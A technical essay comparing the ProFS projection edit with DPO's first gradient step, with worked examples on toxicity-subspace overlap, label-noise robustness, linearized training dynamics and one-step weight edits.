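Here w̄(h) is the expected embedding, the average of all token vectors weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. A column vector times a row vector, such as w_y hᵀ, is a matrix called an outer product.

In the first step, DPO scales every pair's gradient by σ(0) = 1/2. For N pairs of single-token responses, the first gradient of the loss is therefore

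−(β/2N) Σ [(w₊ − w̄(h₊)) h₊ᵀ − (w₋ − w̄(h₋)) h₋ᵀ]

where h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred and the rejected token.

Uppaal and colleagues arrive at a shorter formula, −(β/N) Σ (w₊h₊ᵀ − w₋h₋ᵀ). They omit the factor 1/2, which is harmless because a different learning rate would compensate. They also omit both w̄ terms, arguing that the normalising factors cancel. This is correct only if h₊ and h₋ are the same vector h, in which case the two w̄ terms cancel and each pair contributes (w₊ − w₋)hᵀ.

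Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) explain in *MetaSteer* that, for responses of several tokens, the cancellation is exact at the position where the two responses first diverge, because the model has read the same text up to that point. After that, the two responses have different hidden states.

For whole sentences, the missing terms can matter a lot. Suppose two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected embedding w̄ is then (0.9, 0.1). If the likely token comes next, w_y − w̄ is (0.1, −0.1). If the unlikely token comes next, it is (−0.9, 0.9), which is nine times as long. A predictable "the" therefore contributes very little to a DPO update, but in the shorter formula it counts as much as a swear word.

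The cancellation is also in tension with the factor model, in which h₋ has a toxic component that h₊ lacks. The w̄ terms cancel only if h₋ and h₊ are identical, which rules out this difference. The gradient can still carry information about toxicity in that case, but only through the token vectors w₊ and w₋.

### The two weight changes

With shared hidden states, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

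ΔW = (ηβ/2N) Σ (w₊ − w₋)hᵀ

and the projection edit changes them by

ΔW = −PW

A DPO step and a projection edit have different effects on the output for a new hidden state h′. The DPO step adds (ηβ/2N) Σ (h · h′)(w₊ − w₋), which moves the output towards preferred tokens and away from rejected ones. The shift is larger when h′ resembles the hidden states in the training data. The projection removes the component of W's output along the chosen directions for every h′. Suppose that three outputs have components of 2, 0 and −1 along a toxic direction. The projection would set all three to 0, while a DPO step that shifts each by −1 would leave 1, −1 and −2.

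Adding a vector is therefore a closer match for a DPO step than deleting a direction. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a method for learning a steering vector. It shows that the gradient at the final hidden state points along the difference between the two output vectors, and concludes that DPO moves the hidden states for all prompts in roughly the same direction. Jafari and colleagues point out that the formula implies this only for a fixed pair of tokens, and that the tokens vary between examples. Even if there is no universal direction, the change is still an addition with a definite sign.

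The two changes also differ in whether they depend on the current W. The projection does, and applying it a second time does nothing because there is nothing left to delete. The shared-state DPO formula doesn't contain W, so a second step of the same kind would push the output further, possibly past zero.

The projection also acts on a different side of the matrix than in the derivation. When Uppaal and colleagues expand the gradient with their factor model, the toxic directions B appear on the right of each outer product, which is the input side of W. Removing them there would give W(I − P). ProFS uses (I − P)W, which removes directions from W's output. In GPT-2 medium, only this order is possible, because an MLP output matrix takes 4,096 inputs and produces 1,024 outputs, and P is 1,024 × 1,024. Any real link between the methods must therefore involve the output side, where the DPO gradient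 has w₊ − w₋.

Deleting a single direction v by projection changes W by −v(Wᵀv)ᵀ. A DPO step on one pair is proportional to this change exactly when w₋ − w₊ points along v and h points along Wᵀv, the input direction that makes W write most strongly along v. The first condition is roughly plausible for toxicity, because the rejected tokens include swear words and the top ProFS directions promote swear words. But there is no particular reason for the second to hold, because the hidden states in the training pairs come from whatever text precedes the response.

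All of this assumes plain gradient descent. Many training runs use Adam, an optimizer that rescales every entry of the gradient. Its first step uses only the sign of each entry and changes every weight by the same amount, so the result is even further from a projection edit.

### How much do they overlap?

Uppaal and colleagues tested the connection by computing the first DPO gradient G for the MLP output matrix in each layer, using 8, 32 or 128 pairs. They then measured how much of it lies in the toxic subspace:

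overlap = ‖PG‖ / ‖G‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The baseline replaced G with a random matrix and averaged over ten draws.

A random matrix should give an overlap of about √(k/D), which is 0.044 for two directions out of 1,024. The measured overlap was well above this baseline. It was larger in later layers and grew with the number of pairs. The highest values in Uppaal and colleagues' graph are roughly ten times the baseline, but below 0.5.

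In a real transformer, the gradient is still a sum of outer products, but w₊ − w₋ is replaced by the direction in which the block's output must move to increase the margin. Near the end of the network, few layers remain to transform the output, so this direction should be close to w₊ − w₋. That may be why the overlap is larger there.

An overlap below 0.5 means that less than a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in the subspace that ProFS deletes. The rest may be noise, as the word "denoised" suggests, or it may include things that DPO learns from the pairs besides avoiding swear words, such as the style of Wikipedia. The overlap grows with sample size, which gives some support to the noise explanation, since averaging over more pairs should reduce noise. But if the rest were only sampling noise, the overlap would approach 1 as pairs were added, and a test that stops at 128 pairs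 can't show this.

A random matrix is also too easy a baseline. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf measured the cosine between the first training step on various texts and the direction in weight space that favours harmful answers. It was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for a control that scrambled the link between prompts and code, compared with 0.0000029 for a random direction. Any gradient from real text may therefore align with a given behaviour far more than a random direction does. A better baseline for ProFS would be the DPO gradient from preference pairs about something other than toxicity, which Uppaal and colleagues do not report.

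Even a large overlap might not matter much for behaviour. In another experiment, Nadaf found a small subspace that separates reckless speakers from careful ones, then removed the weight gradient's component in that subspace throughout training. The model gave harmful answers 26.6% of the time, against 26.7% without the intervention. Training on that component alone still produced harmful answers 11.5% of the time. The component was therefore enough to produce some of the behaviour but was not needed for it. These were supervised fine-tuning runs on a single model with 14 billion weights, so DPO may behave differently, but they show that the share of a gradient in a behaviour subspace is a poor guide to how much the behaviour depends on that subspace.

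Uppaal and colleagues also compared the two methods layer by layer. They swapped the weights of a fully trained DPO model into GPT-2 medium, starting with layer 11 alone and adding one layer at a time up to layer 24. They did the same with ProFS. In both cases, swear words became less likely and common tokens such as "a" and "will" became more likely, by up to about one percentage point. Each added layer increased the effect, and the single-layer effects nearly added up to the combined effect. With ProFS, the later layers contributed more.

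Unlike the overlap, this comparison shows that both methods shift the probabilities in the same direction. However, it uses a full DPO run, so it isn't evidence about the first step. Any method that stops a model from swearing must make other tokens more likely, and the ones that gain most will often be common ones. The result is therefore better evidence that the edit can replace DPO in distribution than that the two methods share a mechanism.

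### What the overlap does not measure

A 2-by-2 example shows how two weight changes can overlap and still be very different. Let

W = diag(2, 1) and P = diag(1, 0)

where diag(2, 1) is the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the preferred token have the vector (0, 1) and the rejected token (1, 0), and let both share the hidden state h = (1, 1). Then Wh = (2, 1), so the model gives the rejected token a score of 2 and the preferred token a score of 1.

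The projection changes the weights by −PW, which has −2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The rejected token's score becomes 0 and the preferred token's becomes 1. The DPO step is proportional to (w₊ − w₋)hᵀ, which is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 1), or a matrix with top row (−1, −1) and bottom row (1, 1). If the constant of proportionality is 0.5, the scores become 1 and 2. Both methods now rank the preferred token first, but the projection only lowered the rejected token's score, while DPO also raised the preferred token's score.

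P keeps the top row of the DPO matrix. That row has a norm of √2 and the whole matrix has a norm of 2, so the overlap is √2/2, or about 0.71. The cosine between the two weight changes is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms, which gives 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5.

Swapping the labels, so that people prefer (1, 0), changes the sign of every entry of the DPO step. The overlap is still 0.71, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm, but the cosine is now −0.5. The DPO step now raises the score of (1, 0), while the projection still sets it to 0.

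The overlap also doesn't reflect differences on the input side. With the original labels and a hidden state of (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the overlap is again 0.71, but the cosine is 0 because the projection and the DPO step change separate entries of the top row.

Because −PW lies entirely in the subspace, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the absolute value of its cosine with the DPO step cannot exceed the overlap. The overlaps measured in GPT-2 medium were all below 0.5, so the cosine between the projection and a plain DPO step must also be below 0.5 in every layer. The two weight changes are therefore not the same, but this bound leaves open how similar they are. Uppaal and colleagues report only the unsigned overlap, though computing the cosine would have taken very little extra work.

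*GAW-PO* (2026), a variant of DPO, keeps the sign when it compares gradients, so it can distinguish tokens that an unsigned overlap would treat alike. For each token in the rejected response, it takes the dot product of the token's gradient and the gradient of the preferred response. If the result is positive, suppressing the token would also damage the preferred behaviour, so the method reduces the penalty on it. The method keeps more of the penalty when the result is negative, because the token then conflicts with the preferred response.

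### Why wrong labels hardly affect ProFS

Uppaal and colleagues list robustness to wrong labels among the main advantages of ProFS. They swapped the toxic and harmless texts in a growing share of 500 pairs and applied ProFS and DPO to GPT-2 medium, whose initial toxicity was 48.0%.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO (%) | Toxicity after ProFS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6 | 26.8 |
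| 10% | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| 20% | 44.6 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 40% | 48.0 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 28.2 |

DPO got steadily worse, and ProFS barely changed, because swapping the two texts of a pair doesn't affect the directions that the SVD finds. For a difference matrix T, these directions are the eigenvectors of TᵀT, which is the sum of tᵢtᵢᵀ over all the rows tᵢ. A swap turns tᵢ into −tᵢ, which leaves tᵢtᵢᵀ unchanged. For example, (3, 1) and (−3, −1) both contribute a matrix with the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). DPO averages its pairs with their signs, so two such opposite contributions would cancel.

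If a share p of the labels is wrong, the useful part of DPO's first gradient should shrink to 1 − 2p of its original size. With 20% of labels swapped, DPO should then keep 60% of its original 10.4-point reduction in toxicity, or about 6.2 points, but the reduction was only 3.4 points. With 50% swapped, toxicity should not change on average, but it rose by 3.4 points. Wrong labels therefore harmed the full DPO runs more than expected from the first step.

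In the last row of the table, half the labels are wrong, so the data contain no information about whether people prefer toxic or harmless text. ProFS still makes the model less toxic, because the user has already decided to delete whatever separates the two. Uppaal and colleagues mention in a footnote that ProFS behaves the same with all the labels swapped as with none swapped. If someone marked the toxic text as preferred in every pair, ProFS would still make the model swear less, whereas DPO would train it to swear more.

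In their derivation, Uppaal and colleagues use y₊ for the toxic response and accidentally put it where the DPO loss has the preferred one. A gradient descent step on the loss as written would make the model more toxic. The slip doesn't affect their argument, which concerns the directions the gradient contains, not its sign.

Computing the subspace from gradients would not solve this problem. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a toxicity method that applies an SVD to a matrix of gradients instead of embedding differences. Using gradients may well bring the subspace closer to what training would change, but the method then forms the projection VVᵀ, which is the same for a direction and its opposite.

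### Does centering bring the sign back?

ProFS uses the labels only to compute the centering mean μ, which it takes from the harmless texts. If some labels are wrong, toxic texts enter this mean and change it. The proof that swapped labels have no effect treats μ as fixed, so ProFS is not exactly invariant to label swaps.

In practice the difference is small, because only the direction of μ matters, and Uppaal and colleagues found that the toxic and harmless means of GPT-2 medium point in almost the same direction in every layer, since common words dominate both. Suppose the harmless mean is (10, 0) and the toxic mean is (10, 1), where the first coordinate tracks common words and the second tracks toxicity. With correct labels, centering removes the first axis and the edit deletes (0, 1). If all the labels are swapped, centering removes the direction of (10, 1) and the edit deletes roughly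 (−0.1, 0.995), which is about 6 degrees from (0, 1).

Centering therefore also does little to protect a trait people want. Suppose the second coordinate tracks politeness instead, and the preferred answers are the polite ones, with a mean of (10, 1). Centering on that mean protects only a tiny part of the politeness direction. Nearly all of it remains in the differences between polite and rude answers, so the SVD finds it and the projection deletes it. The model then loses much of its ability to express politeness, even though the user asked for more of it.

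Centering could matter more for behaviours that change the mean a lot. If the two means were (1, 0) and (1, 1), swapping the labels would turn the deleted direction by 45 degrees. The edit would then depend on the labels, but not usefully, because swapping them would only make it delete a different direction.

### Which behaviours suit a projection?

The formula implies that a projection suits behaviours that should be absent, though no experiment here tests this directly. If a model should never use slurs, deleting the direction that produces them does little harm, and the user knows in advance which way the change should go. A projection is less suitable for preferences about how much detail, caution or formality an answer should have. People who prefer slightly shorter answers still want the model to be able to represent length, which a projection would remove.

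Mixed preferences are harder still. Suppose people prefer long answers to half of their questions and short answers to the other half. The differences between preferred and rejected answers then point both ways along a length direction, so their average is close to zero. A user who checked the average would see that there is no single change to make. But the SVD finds a strong length direction, exactly as it would if all the differences pointed the same way. It also doesn't distinguish a sensible preference that depends on the question from a data set in which half the labels are wrong.

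An SVD discards useful information about how closely the differences between internal vectors agree in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 data sets, each with 250 pairs for building a steering vector. On data sets where the differences pointed in similar directions, the steering vector had a larger effect and backfired on fewer prompts. A user of ProFS could check for this agreement before deleting anything.

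The successes of ProFS beyond toxicity mostly fit this account. Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral 7B separately for 19 kinds of harm, and a judge model chose the edited model's answers over the original's in 56% to 88% of comparisons. All 19 are things an answer should not contain. The lowest figure, 56%, was for mental manipulation, which may depend less on particular words than most of the others.

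A user could easily recover the sign by averaging v · tᵢ over the pairs for each deleted direction v, which shows whether the rejected or the preferred texts contain more of it. Each direction needs only one yes-or-no answer, so 500 pairs should be plenty even if a fifth of the labels are wrong. The user could then replace (I − P)W with (I − λP)W, where λ = 0.5 would halve what the block writes along those directions and λ = −0.5 would increase it by half. Choosing λ would take some testing. The edit would still scale positive and negative components alike, so the user would have to add a vector to push the output one way, as DPO does.

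## How much of a full DPO run does its first step capture?

A projection edit resembles DPO's first step at best, and a real run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Even an edit that reproduced the first step perfectly could replace DPO only if the later steps mostly continued in the same direction, and they might not. The network's gradients change as its weights move, so a direction that helps at the start can help less later. DPO also gives a preference pair less weight once the model gets it right, which can change the direction of later steps.

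To separate the effects of changing gradients and changing pair weights, theorists study a simplified model whose gradients never change. Any gap between this model's first step and its trained state comes from changing pair weights, while any gap between the model and the real network comes from changing gradients.

### The linearized model

For each preference pair, let φ be the gradient, at the starting weights, of the difference between the two log-probabilities:

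φ = ∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)

It has one entry for every weight in the network. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, call this vector, multiplied by β, the pair's gradient feature. The margin is zero before training, so for a small weight change Δθ it is approximately

m ≈ φ · Δθ

The linearized model treats this first-order expansion as exact. Suppose a margin depends on a single weight change w as m = 3w + 2w². The gradient at w = 0 is 3, so the linearized margin is 3w. At w = 0.1, the linearized margin is 0.30 and the true margin is 0.32. At w = 1, they are 3 and 5.

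The dot products between features, K_ij = φᵢ · φⱼ, form a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. A small gradient step on pair j changes the margin of pair i in proportion to K_ij, so training on one pair raises the other's margin if K_ij is positive and lowers it if K_ij is negative. In the linearized model, the kernel stays fixed and is enough to calculate every margin at every point in training.

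Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the neural tangent kernel stays constant as an infinitely wide network trains. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to language model fine-tuning and found that it describes only some runs.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses the kernel to study how a training step on one example affects the model's predictions on another, and applies the analysis to DPO. The effect depends on how similar the two examples are, which the kernel measures, and on how wrong the model still is about the training example. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the kernel stayed relatively stable while the errors changed a lot. If language models behave similarly, the changing pair weights matter more than the changing gradients.

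### How close is a real network to its linearized model?

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove a bound on the distance between the two. They add a penalty to the training loss, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the weights θ back towards their starting values θ₀. For a squared-error loss, the weights then satisfy

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

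Here t is the training time, E is the model's initial error on the training data, and L limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move. Without the penalty, the last factor would be t, so at t = 10 it would be 10, compared with about 1 when λ = 1.

If the weights stay close to where they started, the gradients can't change much either. This leads to a bound on the gap between the outputs of the real network and those of the linearized model:

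gap ≤ 2L²E · (4L′E/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

where L′ limits how fast the gradients can change. The bound eventually grows in proportion to t, so it says little about long runs. It also doesn't fall to zero for a network that is exactly linear (L′ = 0), because the proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearized model trained without it.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, with LoRA. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table shows how far the weights moved during training and how far the trained model's outputs were from those of the linearized model.

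| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: output gap | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.37 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 3.40 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 2.52 | 2.79 |

A strong penalty did bring the two models closer together, but it also reduced accuracy. With λ = 50, accuracy on CoLA was 74.6%, compared with about 80% at most other settings. On SST-2, the weights moved furthest with no penalty, yet the output gap was smaller than with λ = 0.1 or λ = 1. The bound therefore gets the general trend right but is a poor guide to the size of the gap in any one run.

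The kernel was much more useful for predicting which tasks would be easy than for deciding which part of the network to train. From 32 training examples, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues calculated the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. When they trained the same part of the network on four tasks, a lower condition number usually went with higher accuracy. But on IMDb film reviews, the condition number ranged from about 10 to 5,899 across different choices of layers and matrices, while accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%.

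The theorem does not cover ordinary DPO, because DPO's loss is logistic and its β controls a penalty on changes to the model's probabilities, while the theorem requires a penalty on changes to the weights. However, DPO runs do use a very low learning rate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a Llama model with 8 billion weights for three epochs (passes through the data), with β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), which concerns image generators, argues that the linear approximation suits slightly fine-tuned models but can break down after long training at high learning rates.

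Small weight changes don't guarantee a good approximation, though. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DPO more than halved GPT-2 medium's toxicity score while barely changing its weights. Zheng and Proutiere (2026) warn in *Curvature-Guided LoRA* that in a network as nonlinear as a language model, small differences in the weights can produce large differences in the loss. They conclude that matching the first gradient does not reliably match the result of full training.

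### Why training turns towards the hardest pairs

Now suppose that the linearized model is exact. The loss for one pair becomes

log(1 + e^(−β φᵢ · Δθ))

This is logistic regression, a standard way to fit a two-way classifier, with the φᵢ as the data and Δθ as the coefficients. At the start every pair has weight σ(0) = 1/2, so the first step follows the average of the features. As training continues, the weights diverge. Sasaki and Sato write the total change after training time T as

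Δθ(T) = β Σ Aᵢ(T) φᵢ

where Aᵢ(T) adds up the weight σ(−βmᵢ) that pair i has had so far. For large margins, this weight shrinks exponentially. A pair with βm = 2 has a weight of 0.12, and a pair with βm = 5 has a weight of 0.007, about 18 times less. The pairs with the smallest margins gradually take over.

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some weight change gives every pair a positive margin. Then the direction of Δθ tends to the maximum-margin direction, by a theorem that Soudry and colleagues proved for logistic regression in 2018. Among all weight changes of the same length, the one in this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Only the pairs tied for the smallest margin, which Sasaki and Sato call support pairs, determine this direction.

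The first step can point far from the maximum-margin direction, as an example with four pairs shows. Suppose three pairs have the feature (2, 0), perhaps because the preferred answer in each avoids insults, and the fourth has (0, 1) because its preferred answer cites a source. The features add up to (6, 1), or (0.986, 0.164) when scaled to length one. A step in this direction raises the margin of each of the first three pairs twelve times as much as that of the fourth. The maximum-margin direction, (0.447, 0.894), raises all four margins equally and is 54 degrees away from the first step.

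This example can be solved for the whole training path. With β = 1, the losses of the four pairs added together, and very small steps, the minority margin m satisfies m + e^m = 1 + t after training time t, which is the learning rate times the number of steps. The majority margin satisfies the same equation with 12t in place of t.

| Training time | Majority margin | Minority margin | Minority pair's share of total weight | Angle from first step |
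|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0° |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 43% | 11° |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 65% | 33° |
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 72% | 43° |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 75% | 46° |
| 1,000,000 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 77% | 50° |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 80% | 54° |

The direction turns quickly at first and then extremely slowly. A run that stopped at time 1 would have turned by only 11 degrees, and at a training time of one million the direction is still 4 degrees from its limit, the maximum-margin direction. Practical runs stop well before they reach that limit.

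In principle, a much larger first step could make up for the neglected minority pair, though raising that pair's margin to 2 would raise the others' to 24. This is possible in the linearized model, but such a large change would probably take a real network far outside the region where that model is accurate.

A larger step doesn't help if the minority conflicts with the majority. If the fourth feature is (−0.5, 1) instead, the sum becomes (5.5, 1). A step in that direction lowers the fourth pair's margin, and a larger step lowers it more. Yet the four pairs are still separable, since the weight change (1, 2) gives the majority a margin of 2 and the minority a margin of 1.5. Full training would find a solution that also gives all four pairs positive margins.

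### A formula for the trained solution

These problems affect edits that copy the first gradient, but a different formula can avoid them. Zheng and Proutiere show that the linearized problem has an exact solution when the loss is squared error. The solution corrects the first gradient for how strongly the training examples already cover each direction.

In the original example, we could require a margin of exactly 1 on every pair. The correction then divides the first coordinate of (6, 1) by 3 × 2² = 12 and the second by 1² = 1, which gives (0.5, 1). This is the maximum-margin direction, found without a training loop. The equal-margin and maximum-margin solutions agree here because all four pairs are support pairs, but they can differ in general.

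The exact solution is hard to compute for a real model because it needs the dot products between all the pairs, and a single φ for an 8-billion-weight model has 8 billion entries. Zheng and Proutiere therefore approximate the correction and use the result only to choose a starting point for LoRA training. On standard language-understanding tasks, this starting point led to faster convergence and better results than other versions of LoRA. Those tasks are supervised, so whether the correction would help with preference pairs is an open question, but it seems a more promising basis for an edit than the raw first gradient.

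### What the maximum-margin result assumes

Separability is a weak assumption in the linearized model of a large network, because there are far more weights than pairs. If no pair's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, we can choose any margin for each pair and find a weight change that produces them all, even when some of the labels are wrong.

When the data contain direct contradictions, no weight change can satisfy every judgement. Suppose four people judge the same two answers and three prefer the first. For those judgements alone, the average loss is smallest when the margin m satisfies σ(βm) = 0.75, or βm = log 3 ≈ 1.10, so training settles there and the margin does not grow for ever. Data sets with one judgement per prompt rarely contain exact contradictions, but near-contradictions have a similar effect because only a very large weight change can satisfy both sides.

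The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps. The Llama run described above used Adam, which can move the weights in a different direction.

Sasaki and Sato's main theorem also assumes that each feature is sparse, with most of its entries close to zero. This fits their measurements of five models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, where 91% to 95% of the entries in a typical DPO feature were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the gradients of tokens shared by the two responses cancel, and they use the result to explain why separately trained DPO changes interfere less with one another. The turn towards hard pairs doesn't depend on this assumption.

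### Do a few pairs dominate real runs?

Sasaki and Sato tested this on actual networks. The weight σ(−βm) depends only on a pair's margin, so they could record it during ordinary DPO training without linearizing anything. They used 1,000 pairs for each model and calculated the top 10% of pairs' share of the total weight. If all pairs had equal weight, that share would be 10%.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
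|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10.9% (epoch 1) | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 medium | 11.0% (epoch 1) | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.8% (epoch 1) | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B | 11.2% (epoch 1) | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

After one epoch, the pairs still counted almost equally, so an average of the gradients fairly describes which pairs drove the update up to that point. By the third epoch, a tenth of the pairs held about half of the weight in Llama-3-8B. Three epochs is a normal length for a DPO run, so this imbalance can arise in practice as well as in the theoretical limit.

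For the two larger models, the table may overstate the share of the weight that the top 10% of pairs hold over the whole run. Sasaki and Sato define the weight as a running total since the start of training, but the top pairs' share of such a total could hardly rise this fast. If the weights stay nearly equal in the first epoch, each pair adds about 0.5, and no pair can add more than 1 in the second. The top 10% could then hold at most about a quarter of the total after two epochs, well below the reported 40% or so. Perhaps the later figures cover each epoch separately, or the first figure comes from early in the first epoch. In either case, a minority of pairs dominates the later updates.

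How much the margins have grown also matters more than the number of epochs. One pass through 1,000 pairs takes at most 1,000 updates, and far fewer with ordinary batch sizes. The LLM-jp-4 run used about 600 updates for each pass through its data. In a run like that, the hard pairs could start to dominate within the first epoch.

For GPT-2, Sasaki and Sato also estimated an upper bound on the number of support pairs. Each support pair has the same margin γ along the maximum-margin direction, so their number can't exceed the kernel's largest eigenvalue divided by γ². With 100 preference pairs, the bound was 14 for GPT-2 small and 11 for GPT-2 medium. In other respects, the models were still far from the limit of long training. On the same 100 pairs, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses in GPT-2 medium was 12 after one epoch, 54 after 100 epochs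 and 129 after 1,000.

Some hard pairs represent a rare but legitimate preference that the average neglects, and others are mislabelled. A mislabelled pair conflicts with the rest of the data, so its margin stays low and its weight stays high. This may be why swapped labels harmed the full DPO runs of Uppaal and colleagues more than one would predict from the first step alone. If so, stopping early, or using an edit based on the average, helps on noisy data but does worse on clean data with important exceptions.

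### Do later steps keep the early direction?

Some evidence from other kinds of training suggests that gradients keep a similar direction, at least for a while. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) examines image classifiers fine-tuned on seven data sets. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, and the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. A cosine of 0.8 still allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees. An epoch also contains many steps, so its gradient is much less noisy than a single step's.

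The most detailed studies concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes solutions to problems and a program checks the final answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training. The typical R² was about 0.8, where 1 means a perfectly straight path, compared with about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. They attribute the difference to noise, because a reward for the final answer gives little information about any particular token, so rare patterns average out and the model keeps moving along the most common ones.

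This explanation gives no strong reason to expect such straight paths from DPO. DPO's pairs also carry only one label per response, but its loss shifts weight to the pairs that the model still gets wrong, which bends the path.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the straight paths to skip most of a run. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model for 75 steps, used an SVD to find the main direction in which each weight matrix was moving, and extrapolated that movement to step 500. The extrapolated model solved 71.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, while the model trained for all 500 steps solved 71.5%. For an 8-billion-weight model, extrapolating from the first fifth of the run gave 87.4%, compared with 88.5% for full training.

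The method can also fail badly. When Wei and colleagues extended the first 50 steps of the 8-billion-weight model to step 1,000, its accuracy fell to 22.7%, compared with 73.9% before any training. Even the successes required dozens of real training steps, so they show that a short run can sometimes replace a long one but don't establish that the first step alone can.

### A weight shift computed before training

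In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) come closer to a one-step edit. Before any reinforcement learning, they had Qwen3-0.6B answer mathematics problems and used its responses, without correct answers or rewards, to look for the direction in weight space that changes the model's output probabilities fastest. This direction is the top eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of GGᵀ over the model's own responses, where G is the gradient of a response's log-probability.

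A single shift of the weights along this direction raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems by 13.8 percentage points, from 44.0% to 57.8%. Forty steps of reinforcement learning raised it by 26.4 points, so the shift achieved about half as much. Random shifts of the same size changed accuracy by only about 1 point.

The shift worked mainly by making the model reason at greater length, and its responses became about four times as long. The prompt format in this experiment had made the model less likely to reason before answering, and the edit restored that behavior.

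The edit depended partly on reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues set the size of the shift using a checkpoint from step 40 of a trained model. Doubling the shift made responses so long that many hit the length limit, and accuracy fell. Someone also has to choose the sign, since an eigenvector doesn't have one, and a projection edit has the same limitation. Moving towards longer answers helped the Qwen3 models, but Llama-3.2-1B improved when moved towards shorter answers that followed the required format more often.

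Lin and colleagues then split the weight change from reinforcement learning into two parts. The part within six such directions gave 15.7 points of improvement on its own, about 60% of the total. The rest, spread thinly over the network, gave 7.5 points on its own and made answers only slightly longer. It also transferred better to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where it raised accuracy under strict format rules by 6.9 points. The six-direction part cut that accuracy nearly in half because its longer answers broke the format.

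A single step can give the wrong direction for the most visible change in a run. Lin and colleagues replayed the first update of their reinforcement learning run and found that its predicted net effect was to make responses slightly shorter, but by step 10 the average response had grown from 585 tokens to 964. The components that lengthened responses were consistent from step to step and added up, while many of the others did not.

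The study shows that a single weight change can switch on a behaviour the model already has, even when reinforcement learning later adds more diffuse improvements that the weight change misses. Stopping a model from swearing is probably also a matter of switching on existing behaviour, which would fit the good results of edits on toxicity. However, the study used no preference data, and the Fisher direction is not a DPO gradient.

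### A check to run on a trained model

Anyone with a DPO checkpoint and its starting weights, θ₀, can measure how linear the run was. If Δθ is the change in weights from training, a model with half of that change has weights θ₀ + ½Δθ. They can then calculate each pair's margin under this model and under the fully trained one, preferably on held-out pairs. If the linearized model is accurate between the starting and trained weights, each margin under the half-changed model should be half the margin under the fully trained one.

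Suppose a pair has a margin of 2 with half of the weight change applied and 5 with all of it applied. If the margin follows the curve a·s + b·s², where s is the fraction applied, then a = 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 and b = 5 − 3 = 2. The gradient at the starting weights then accounts for 3 of the 5 points, and the change in the gradient along the way accounts for the other 2. Measuring the margin at a quarter and three quarters of the change would show whether the curve fits.

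Looking at individual pairs matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. The arithmetic and the test should also use 32-bit numbers. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight of 0.6 can change only in steps of about 0.004, so halving a small change may round it away.

Margins that grow in proportion rule out changing gradients as a major problem along this path, but the hard pairs may still have turned the run away from the direction of its first step. Calculating σ(−βm) for every training pair under the final model tests for this. If the values are all similar, the average gradient still summarizes the training pairs reasonably well. If most are near 0 and a few are near 1, those few pairs now dominate the gradient, and an edit based on the average will probably miss their effect.

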